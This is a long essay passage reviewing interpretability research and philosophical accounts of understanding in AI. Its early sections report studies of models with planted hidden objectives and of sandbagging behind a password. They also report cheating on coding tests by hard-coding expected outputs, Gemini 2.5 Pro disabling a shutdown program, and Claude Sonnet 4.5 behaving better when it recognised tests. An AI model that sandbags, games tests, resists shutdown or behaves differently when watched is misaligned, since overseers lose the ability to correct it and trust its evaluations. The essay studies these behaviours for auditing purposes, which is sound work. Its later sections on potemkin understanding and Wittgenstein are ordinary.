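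Two cases illustrate the difficulty. One model argued against AI regulation when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone. After a sparse autoencoder found features related to AI governance, the agent asked about policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. With many half-written answers, it succeeded in 15. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder again found relevant features, such as one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

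Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted simpler secrets. One model answered according to whether its user was a man or a woman, but denied knowing which. Another followed encoded instructions and would not reveal them. A small language model acting as auditor guessed each of these secrets more than 90 per cent of the time when it could start the other model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and have it continue. Tools that read the models' internals also helped, but less. The paper's convincing explanation is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations may contain no trace of it. The techniques mostly failed on a third model, which gave hints about a secret word, until the researchers combined them, for instance by asking for the word in another language.

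The exception is sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team tried to find the underperforming models and failed. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90 per cent for all three normal models and at only 25 per cent for one of the sandbagging ones. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, still considered methods that read a model's internals significantly more promising than questioning it. Simple classifiers trained to recognise deception from the activations worked fairly well until the first team gave its models irrelevant habits, such as using too many double negatives. These habits set off false alarms and made the second team less confident in the classifiers.

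Sandbagging is probably harder to uncover by questioning than a preference for Russia, which eventually appears in what the model writes. A weak model and a strong one that holds back can give the same wrong answers. Further training exposed the hidden ability, and a single demonstration of a task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance on it. But models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

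Tools that read a model's internals therefore do not generally beat questioning in these games, and asking many varied questions worked better for most planted behaviours. In several cases the internals did contain useful information, but the agent failed to use it. A more capable investigator might succeed.

### Planted and unplanned objectives

A planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small and readable part of what a network represents. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their types of model almost entirely on examples related to the secret. This biased the activations so strongly towards the secret that tools for reading internals looked unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. The tools' advantage shrank when the researchers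 mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations. An objective that emerges gradually over months of training on varied material could be spread more widely through the network.

Planted objectives may be harder to find in one respect, though, because researchers train these models specifically not to confess, while an unplanned fault may be in plain view. A Google DeepMind team investigated such a fault in the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems on a computer and had been warned that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction came first. If so, a sentence giving the shutdown priority should end the resistance, and when the team added one to the prompt, the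 model always complied. There was no planted answer to check the explanation against, but the team had tested a prediction that could have failed. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resist even with such a sentence, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

The difficulty of finding a planted objective also varies greatly with the kind of model. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest of the four kinds and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind most resembles future models, and recommend testing tools on many kinds. That is sensible, but objectives that nobody planted could still be harder to find than those in any of the four.

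### When a model recognises a test

All such tests depend on the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Anthropic found that this assumption did not hold when it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

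Researchers at Anthropic then looked for the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to recognising a test. They recorded the activations for two contrasting prompts and subtracted one set from the other. When they removed this direction as the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent.

The direction might also contain something related to misconduct itself, in which case removing it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's team raises this explanation and considers it unlikely. The result is harder to interpret because removing several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it behave worse. Either the model still recognised the test without mentioning it, or removing the direction that changed its behaviour did more than suppress recognition.

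A larger test does not solve the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests, and that it recognises 95 per cent of tests. The measured rate will be 5 per cent of 8 per cent, or 0.4 per cent, and running ten times as many scenarios of the same kind will make researchers more certain of the wrong figure. Held-out cases don't help, since the model can recognise those too. The test itself produces a distribution shift. More realistic scenarios might help, but researchers usually have language models write them, and according to Google DeepMind's team the model can tell when a language model wrote a text.

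A strict definition of "misaligned" would not have fixed Anthropic's tests either. Even if the graders judged every answer correctly, the sample of situations was unrepresentative. Intervening on the model's internals helped, although the people who did it had a very incomplete idea of how the model worked.

One of the behaviours in *AuditBench* reproduces the problem on a small scale. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so an investigator who talks to it as an ordinary user sees nothing odd. The agent rarely found this behaviour through conversation. When the agent made the model write users' messages, the invented users claimed to be from Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

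### What understanding is for

Google DeepMind's team regards the Sonnet 4.5 case as an argument for working on "proxy tasks", which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for problems expected with future ones. Finding a hidden objective is one such task, and so is predicting which change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user. The team once aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, and its leader, Neel Nanda, had produced the best-known success of that approach, the account of addition modulo 113. It has now given up that aim. Barez and colleagues list the team's new "pragmatic" approach and the "ambitious" one, which still aims at a complete account, among six orientations in the field.

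The pragmatic case rests on how easily researchers fool themselves. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations. The error fell, but nobody could say what the improvement made possible. The team learned far more from trying the autoencoders on tasks such as detecting harmful requests. Complete reverse engineering also still looks far off, because larger autoencoders continue to leave errors and networks often compensate for disabled parts. If partial knowledge is enough for the tasks that matter and complete knowledge may never come, researchers should work on those tasks and judge their methods by the results.

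The team admits that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss models that lie without writing them. The team's remedy is to keep asking how the proxy task might differ from the real goal, and to change the task when it does.

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, thinks the pragmatic approach gives up too much. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own views. He compares the approach to fixing software by switching settings on and off until it works. The fix may last, but the person who made it doesn't know when it will fail. Someone who knows why it works can tell which changes would break it, which matters a great deal if future AI systems are very different from present ones. Understanding also settles questions that behaviour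 leaves open. A programmer who prints out a few values at a time gets a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture of a fault, while a debugger shows the program's whole state as it runs and may reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

Gao concedes that nobody has a "watertight definition" of full understanding, but he doesn't think this is holding the field back. He points out that AI has advanced very quickly although "artificial general intelligence" is hard to define. Researchers can test an explanation by replacing a network's activations with those the explanation predicts and seeing whether performance suffers. He writes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this type, so researchers can measure plenty of improvement before anyone has to say what a perfect score would mean. As evidence of progress, he cites a circuit from 2022 that involved more than two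 dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. His own team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. But it did so in networks it had trained from the start to have few connections, and he can only guess that the methods will extend to ordinary ones.

A commenter on Gao's post argued that full understanding is out of reach if it means that a person can answer any question about a network, because networks learn more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. Even being certain of one answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than before, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that developers who use a detector to train away bad behaviour also train the model to evade the detector, but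 may be able to remove the cause of the behaviour if they understand it.

Both sides judge an explanation by what people can do with it, but they disagree about which cases should count. The cases Gao cares about most involve systems that don't exist yet. *AuditBench* provides a little evidence for his side. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models whose training had not treated confessions as bad examples. On models whose training had, tools that had helped before often made the agent do worse, so success did not carry over even to a slightly different task. But the tools that failed to carry over included those that read internals, so reading a network's internals doesn't guarantee success on a new task either.

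Gao could fairly reply that those tools supply clues but don't explain how the network works. The networks that add numbers are a better test of his claim, with mixed results. The clock formula failed on networks with a different form of attention, but the idea of numbers arranged around a circle carried over and gave researchers a starting point for studying the new networks.

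## Language models that define a concept but misapply it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When they asked it for text in that scheme, it produced words that don't rhyme. When asked separately, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers. They call such failures "potemkins", after the sham Potemkin villages. Their test of whether a network understands a concept resembles the one the grandmasters took on new chess positions, except that the models could also state the definition.

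### Keystones

A few questions are usually enough to test whether a pupil understands haikus. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, this works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

To make this precise, they take the set of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept, including possible examples and possible definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. A keystone is a minimal set of strings S such that, for every interpretation f that people actually have,

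if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

In other words, a person who gets the whole keystone right must have the correct interpretation. Suppose people only ever misunderstand haikus in two ways, by expecting 5-8-5 or by accepting any three lines:

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-6-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | valid | invalid | invalid |
| Expects 5-8-5 | invalid | valid | invalid |
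| Accepts any three lines | valid | valid | valid |
| Rejects every poem | invalid | invalid | invalid |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself because both kinds of confused person wrongly accept it. But a model that rejects every poem also passes this test, although no person has that interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, and they call the 5-7-5 poem that the model wrongly rejects a potemkin. Exams written for people are therefore valid tests for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. Otherwise, a good score predicts good scores on similar exam questions, but little about how well the model will use the concept in other tasks.

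The definition of a keystone is strict, but applying it requires a list of the misunderstandings people have, which nobody has compiled. Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku has understood it. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students memorise definitions to pass exams without understanding much. That is a fair objection to the claim about people, and it makes definitions look even worse as a test of understanding, especially since many people apply words correctly without being able to define them.

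### Seven models and 32 concepts

The study covered seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory, and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, so they would nearly always have passed a test of understanding that required only a definition.

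The models then had to use the concepts. They classified examples as instances or non-instances, generated instances that met extra conditions (such as a haiku about friendship containing the word "shield"), and edited examples to make them fit or not fit the concept. The potemkin rate, which is the rate of failure on concepts that the model had defined correctly, was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

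These three figures are not on the same scale. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong classifications to make a rate of 1 equal to chance:

0.55 = 2 × 0.275.

The models therefore misclassified 27.5 per cent of the examples. If a model knew some answers and decided the rest by coin toss, 0.55 would be the share decided by coin toss. The LessWrong post argues that doubling inflates the results, but it wrongly halves all three rates. Only the classification rate was doubled, so the models did fail 40 per cent of the generating and editing tasks.

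The overall rates hide large differences between subjects. Averaging the seven models' published results, with the doubling removed, gives these approximate failure rates:

| | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

A model that lacked a concept altogether should do badly at all three tasks. In game theory, the models classified most examples correctly but usually failed to generate one, whereas for biases they were better at generating. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. One game theory task asked for a table of nine outcomes with an exact number of Pareto optimal ones, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse, and sometimes every number in the table had to be different. Someone who knows what Pareto optimality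 means could easily get this wrong. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edited answers, so the overall rate for editing mostly reflects that subject.

### Would people do better?

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how people perform on the same items. They report an impression that people who understand the concepts would not make such mistakes, and give examples. In one, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, then failed to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any number between 5 and 9 would work, and few adults who can state the rule would get this wrong. But they chose the examples to illustrate their point, so the examples can't show how often people would fail across the whole set.

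The psychological items are the most doubtful. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each writer showed a particular bias, and the majority opinion counted as correct. If each psychologist independently gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time (an invented figure), the majority would be right 90 per cent of the time, and a fourth, equally skilled psychologist would agree with it only 74 per cent of the time. By the study's formula, that psychologist would have a potemkin rate of 0.52. The models averaged about 0.69 on these items, so much of their apparent failure could be ordinary disagreement between experts.

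This explanation doesn't work for the game theory tasks that a computer program graded, because their answers are not in dispute. For instance, you can calculate whether a table contains a Nash equilibrium. A person might find some of these tasks hard too.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) gives separate evidence that models' concepts differ from people's. It used 21 models to repeat earlier experiments on abstract concepts. When the models listed properties, they mentioned internal states less often than people do, and their answers resembled each other's much more than they resembled people's. Larger models did no better, but the models did reasonably well when they rated concepts instead. These results support the premise that models' concepts can differ from ours, but they don't show that the potemkin rates are right, because a model can list unusual associations without misunderstanding the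 concept.

### A missing concept or an unreliable one

A model may fail because it has the wrong idea of a concept or because it applies the right idea inconsistently. To distinguish the two, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked in a separate query whether each was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o and less than 2 per cent for o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering.

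These contradictions are a problem for the formal account, in which an interpretation assigns one verdict to each string. A model that writes a near-rhyme and then classifies it as not a near-rhyme has given two verdicts on the same string. Such a model has no single interpretation of the concept, so it can't have a mistaken one in the paper's sense.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* also describes a simulation with larger keystones, which gives some idea of how the failures are distributed. A model had to define a concept correctly and give up to four correct classifications. It then counted as understanding the concept if it answered ten more questions correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 when four correct classifications were also required.

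Ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model that was right 85 per cent of the time on every concept would reach it for about 20 per cent of concepts, since 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20. Requiring four more correct answers first would not change that share, because the model would be equally unreliable on all of them. At the other extreme, suppose a model fully understood 19 per cent of the concepts and guessed on the rest. It would guess four answers correctly one time in 16, so the share would rise to

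0.19 / (0.19 + 0.81/16) ≈ 0.79.

The observed 0.40 lies between these extremes. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models had a partial and uneven grasp of many concepts, rather than understanding some and merely reciting the rest.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tried to estimate potemkin rates automatically. After a model answered an exam question correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. It also graded versions into which it had deliberately introduced an error. The grades were wrong about 31 per cent of the time, which gives a doubled rate of 0.62. The paper calls this a lower bound because a model can also fail to notice its own mistakes. But the procedure also counts a potemkin when the model fails to introduce a real error and then correctly accepts the answer, so the figure is a less secure lower bound than the paper suggests.

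### Newer models

The models in the potemkin study are now old. Later studies measure similar gaps with different questions, so they can't show how much the original rates have changed. They do show that the gap has become small on some tasks.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on 400 scenarios about human rights in everyday circumstances. All 15 scored higher for comprehending a situation than for working out what it allowed the person to do. The average drop was 24 per cent. For GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest model, the drop was only 5 per cent, from 4.41 to 4.17 on a five-point scale, while the next three models' scores dropped by 12 to 13 per cent. The two scales may not be equally hard, but that would not explain why the strongest model's score dropped so much less.

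Letting a model reason before it answers can make a large difference. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models had to judge whether answers were acceptable and also list all the acceptable answers. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing than at judging on one type of task, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.08 lower. Both models had a large gap on computer code. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's listing score on the first type of task rose from 0.673 to 0.976, and the gap almost disappeared. Its weights were the same in both conditions, so it must already have had what it needed for the task.

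Other studies also suggest that models often have the relevant knowledge but don't use it. *CORE* (2025) asked models that had failed a mathematics exercise to describe the concept behind it, and in most cases they did so correctly. *KLEAR* (2026), which tests models in Korean, kept the required knowledge the same but made the questions demand more application at each level. Supplying the knowledge fixed most errors at the middle level but left more uncorrected at the highest, where accuracy ranged from 62.7 to 94.3 per cent. Telling the models how to apply the knowledge then raised the accuracy of all eight.

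*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model recognised characters' mental states in 99.4 per cent of cases but answered only 27.5 per cent of questions correctly when it had to apply that information. Help in the prompt or further training closed part of this gap. Success after further training is weaker evidence that the model already had the ability than success after help in the prompt, because the training may have taught it something new.

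Whether help in the prompt should count depends on whose understanding we mean. In *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024) describe a man, Bob, who is bad at explaining or identifying safe driving but has an excellent record when he follows a safety system's prompts. Bob and the system drive safely together, but neither could do so alone. Similarly, a model that succeeds only when someone tells it how to apply a concept is useful to someone who can give that help, but much less useful to someone who can't.

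*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models can recognise when a software term is used in the wrong context but judge definitions of it unreliably, sometimes rejecting correct ones. The potemkin study instead had models write definitions, which is easier to do from memory than judging unfamiliar wording.

### Orbits without Newton's law

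A network can also make good predictions without the concept that a scientist would use to explain them. Keyon Vafa, who worked on the potemkin study, and other colleagues examined this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets, and it learned to predict the planets' positions well. Newton explained such orbits by a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

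where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything equivalent to Newton's law by examining its inductive bias, the way a learner tends to generalise when its data fit more than one rule. They trained the network further on examples of the forces, then looked for a formula that matched its new predictions. A network that had organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's law should have generalised in line with it, but the formulas they recovered made no physical sense and differed between samples.

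The network may still have understood something about orbits despite this result. Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton published his law, and an astronomer can use an ellipse to predict a planet's position without calculating any force. But Newton's law also applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe. Testing only predictions of a planet's next position would not show whether the network had learned Newton's law or only the ellipses.

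### Accounts that allow for partial understanding

Two recent philosophical accounts hold that networks have some understanding, while taking such failures seriously. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) says that a system understands a property of something when it has an adequate internal model of it. The model must track real regularities, have a stable connection to the thing it represents, and support reliable predictions. A regularity is real if a finite description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts appreciably better than chance. Memorising the training data therefore doesn't count as understanding, and understanding comes in degrees.

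Freeborn thinks networks often meet these conditions but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. Networks tend to represent a subject in terms that don't match its natural variables, and their competence is spread over many pieces that work locally instead of following from a few general principles.

One of his illustrations is a network with 697 adjustable numbers that learned the shape of a landscape from 262,144 points. The landscape has a smooth peak, a crater and ripples, and a one-line formula describes it exactly. The network approximates it with many flat pieces joined at the edges. It has found a regularity, since it needs far fewer numbers than there are points. But far enough outside the area it learned, any network of this type continues in straight lines, while the formula continues to ripple. The network's predictions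 can therefore be excellent on held-out points from the same area and fail on points far outside it.

The orbit network fits this description well, but the description is harder to apply to language models. Freeborn says that one would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them an understanding of the world. He is also proposing a way to use the word "understanding", and does not claim to capture its ordinary meaning. A critic could reject the proposal and still accept everything he reports about where the networks succeed and fail.

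Beckmann and Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), rely more on evidence from inside networks. They distinguish three levels of understanding. At the conceptual level, a network has a feature that connects different appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature connects a Greek sentence about the bridge with a photograph of it. At the next level, the network connects features into facts and keeps track of changing facts, such as the positions of pieces on a board. At the highest level, which they call principled understanding, it replaces memorised facts with a circuit that connects them. The network that adds modulo 113 did this when it stopped relying on memorised sums.

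The levels help to explain how a model can seem to understand a concept and then misuse it, because a model with a feature for haikus may lack a circuit for counting syllables. But failures to apply a concept still count against the model's understanding, even when the network has a feature for it, especially for someone who regards understanding as an ability rather than an inner process.

Beckmann and Queloz also stress that networks can run several mechanisms for the same task in parallel, which makes their understanding very different from a person's. In the rhyme example, one mechanism might produce the explanation of the scheme while another chooses the words of the poem without making them rhyme. Outside researchers can't check this in GPT-4o because OpenAI has not published its weights, but they could in Llama 3.3, which has open weights and was also in the potemkin study.

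## Wittgenstein on games and on continuing a number series

The potemkin study treats a concept as a function that marks every string as valid or invalid, and assumes that a few well-chosen answers reveal which function a person has in mind. Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned both ideas in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He used games to ask whether a usable concept needs a sharp boundary, and a pupil continuing a number series to ask what it is to have grasped a rule. Critics of interpretability usually cite the games, but the number series is the more serious problem for researchers who rely on tests.

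### What games have in common

Wittgenstein asks his readers to look at the things people call games instead of assuming that they must all share a feature. Many board games and card games are contests between players, but a person playing patience has no opponent. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it can't win or lose. Chess and tennis take very different kinds of skill. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has no competition and takes hardly any skill.

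He calls these overlapping similarities "family resemblances", because members of a family share a build, a gait or an eye colour in different combinations. He also compares a concept to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres and not from a single fibre running its whole length. He thinks it is just playing with words to say that all games share something because each has at least one property from a long list. Such a list would also be little help with a new kind of game, since people would have to decide whether it was a game before they knew what to add.

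Wittgenstein argues that nobody has drawn a boundary around the concept of a game, although anyone can draw one for a special purpose. People measured distances in paces before anybody defined a pace as 75 centimetres. The logician Gottlob Frege compared a concept to an area and held that an area with vague boundaries is not an area. Wittgenstein replies that one can point to a spot in a city square and say "Stand roughly there", and the other person will know what to do. People teach the word "game" in much the same way, by describing some games and adding that these and similar things are games. He doesn't consider examples a poor substitute for a definition, because a learner can misunderstand a definition too.

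Philosophers have applied the idea of family resemblance to many other words, including "woman". *Family resemblances and criteria* argues that resemblance is not what makes games a family, though many readers of *Philosophical Investigations* think it is. A son belongs to his father's family even if he looks nothing like him. Almost any two things are alike in some respect, so if resemblance were enough, nearly everything would count as a game.

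### Suits's definition

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game, in summary, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Thomas Hurka sets out the full definition in his half of *Games and the Good*, written with John Tasioulas. A player pursues a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient means, so a golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. The player also accepts the rules because they make the activity possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses inefficient means, but he isn't playing, because he would rather have the machine.

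Hurka finds this persuasive and concludes that Wittgenstein was wrong. He adds that a few counterexamples wouldn't matter much, as long as the definition picks out something unified, interesting and close to what people mean by "game".

*On the Concept of a Game* (2011) argues that Suits's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. Ring-a-ring-a-roses looks like a problem for them, because the children who fall down aren't avoiding an easier way to do it. A follower of Suits could call it a dance, but would then be correcting ordinary usage instead of describing it. In *A critique of Suits’s (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein’s position on the definability of ‘game’* (2019), Johnson and Hudecki also deny that Suits found a feature common to all games. Their main point is that Wittgenstein did not object to definitions, only to the idea that every definition must state an essence.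 Arjoranta, writing about a field whose researchers keep redefining "game", similarly treats definitions as practical tools.

Hurka comes close to this position because he tolerates counterexamples. A definition that needn't quite fit the English word is one of the boundaries Wittgenstein said anyone could draw. But Suits found that games have far more in common than Wittgenstein's examples suggest. His partial success is a reason not to conclude that a word has no definition just because nobody has produced one yet.

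The dispute about networks hardly depends on who is right about "game". Children learned the word, and adults argued sensibly about doubtful cases, long before 1978. "Understand" may work in the same way. Researchers can explain what they mean with examples, such as the account of addition modulo 113, and contrast these with a bare list of weights. When they need a sharp boundary, they can set a threshold. Wittgenstein discusses "understand" himself and says that the criteria for it are more complicated than they seem. He adds that definitions usually fail to resolve philosophical paradoxes, and that calling a word "indefinable" helps even less. He therefore gives little support to a critic who quotes him only to say that nobody can define "understand".

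The comparison with games is limited, though, because people agree about nearly all the games they come across, and Wittgenstein thought that communication depends on such agreement in judgements. Interpretability researchers agree much less. They dispute whether a clock network and a pizza network, which are among the best-studied networks, run the same algorithm. When people disagree about a word's central cases, as they rarely do with "game", they may need an agreed test for applying it.

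### The pupil who writes 1004

In the other argument, a teacher trains a pupil to write down number series on command. The pupil learns "add 2" through exercises and tests that go up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She objects, and he replies that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally takes the order as others would take an instruction to increase the step by 2 after every thousand. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because they fit both his rule and hers.

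The problem is a general one. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2n, where n is the position in the series, and the next number is then 10. But it also fits

2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4),

because one of the brackets is zero for each of the first four numbers. For n = 5, this rule gives 10 + 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 34. Multiplying the added term by a different number would give a different continuation, and a longer series only needs more brackets. So no finite list of correct answers singles out one rule.

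The teacher will say that she meant 1002 to follow 1000. Wittgenstein agrees, in the sense that she would have said 1002 if someone had asked. But she didn't think of that step when she gave the order, let alone of every later step, such as writing 100,036 after 100,034. Giving the pupil an algebraic formula wouldn't settle which number comes next either, because people can apply a formula in more than one way.

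Wittgenstein uses another example to examine the idea that understanding is a state inside the pupil that produces the written numbers. One person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another, watching, suddenly says "Now I can go on!" He may have tried formulas until n² + n − 1 fitted, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or recognised the series. Or he may have thought nothing in particular and just written 41. None of these events is the understanding, since the formula could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. Even if researchers found something that happened every time, they would still have to explain why that should be the understanding.

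Wittgenstein accepts that people have thoughts and feelings when they understand something, but he denies that "understanding" names one of these processes. The man's circumstances justify him in saying he can go on, for instance that he has learned algebra and used such formulas before. Other people judge whether he was right by what he does next. Wittgenstein connects "understand" with "can" and with mastering a technique, as ability accounts later did. He says nobody can state how far the pupil must continue a series to count as having mastered it, though getting it right once in a hundred attempts is not enough.

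Wittgenstein holds that people can follow a rule without first interpreting it. If they had to interpret it, the interpretation would need another interpretation, and so on. He traces to this misunderstanding the paradox that rules can't guide anyone because any continuation can be made to fit some rule. A walker who comes to a signpost usually just follows it, because he has learned to and there is a custom of using signposts. Someone could wonder whether to go the opposite way, but the sign is in order if it normally serves its purpose.

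### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke developed a sceptical version of the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", where

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

In that case you should have answered 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about you shows that you meant plus.

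If you say that you were following an instruction to count two heaps together, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. If you say that you were disposed to answer 125, Kripke replies that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. He adds that a disposition determines what you would say, not what you ought to say. He concludes that no fact about you, considered in isolation, answers the sceptic. According to his "sceptical solution", people may say that you mean addition when your answers agree often enough with those of your community.

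Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, and separately John McDowell, objected that this is not Wittgenstein's view. Kripke relies heavily on the passage that states the paradox, but in the next paragraph Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding. On their reading, Wittgenstein did not need a sceptical solution because he rejected the assumption that leads to the problem. The text supports them on this. However, Kripke had presented the argument as Wittgenstein's remarks had struck him, and had not claimed to be certain of Wittgenstein's intentions. The puzzle also needs an answer even if it is not Wittgenstein's.

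Addition modulo 113 is a function like quus, but it isn't contrived. It matches ordinary addition whenever the total is below 113, so a learner who has seen only such sums could have learned either. For 68 + 57, ordinary addition gives 125, while addition modulo 113 gives 12.

### Which rule a network follows

This argument raises a difficulty for operational definitions of understanding, because no finite set of tests determines which rule a network follows, or which concept a researcher has in mind when naming a feature. A strict definition wouldn't remove the difficulty, since people can also apply the words of a definition differently. But researchers can still rule out many of the alternative rules and concepts.

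Which cases are tested matters more than how many. If a rival rule gives a different answer in 1 per cent of cases, the chance that 300 randomly chosen cases include none of these is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. But if all the tests stop at 1000, no number of them will show that the pupil is following a different rule. Researchers therefore need tests on which a particular rival would give a different answer, such as numbers on opposite sides of the dial for the pizza algorithm.

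Wittgenstein says that an explanation should prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every one that somebody can imagine. This works well between people because they have similar natures and training, so a pupil who is told to keep adding 2 will very rarely write 1004 after 1000. Networks don't share that background, so researchers have to seriously consider stranger possibilities than a teacher does. Few people would have guessed, for example, that a network might add numbers by finding the point halfway between them.

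Some networks accept so few inputs that a researcher can try them all. The network that adds modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible sums, and a researcher who checked each one would know every answer it gives, but would still have to find out how it computes them. Tests of how a network computes can also leave several explanations possible, as they did for the tiny network with eighty-five circuits.

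Knowledge of the mechanism narrows the options further, though Wittgenstein was wary of appealing to it in the human case. He imagines someone saying that if we knew the brain better, we could see the moment when a pupil's "reading connexion" formed, and he asks what that person knows about this. In his view, it makes no sense to ask which word a pupil first really read, unless someone stipulates an answer, such as the first in a run of fifty correct words. But he allows that a machine that turns written marks into sounds may be different, because one could say that it began to read once somebody had wired up certain parts.

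Trained networks are much closer to that machine, because researchers can inspect every part. In the network that learned modular addition, the angle mechanism grew for thousands of training passes before the network's accuracy on held-out sums jumped. The network therefore began to add earlier if judged by its parts than if judged by its accuracy. Researchers can report both times without deciding which is the real beginning.

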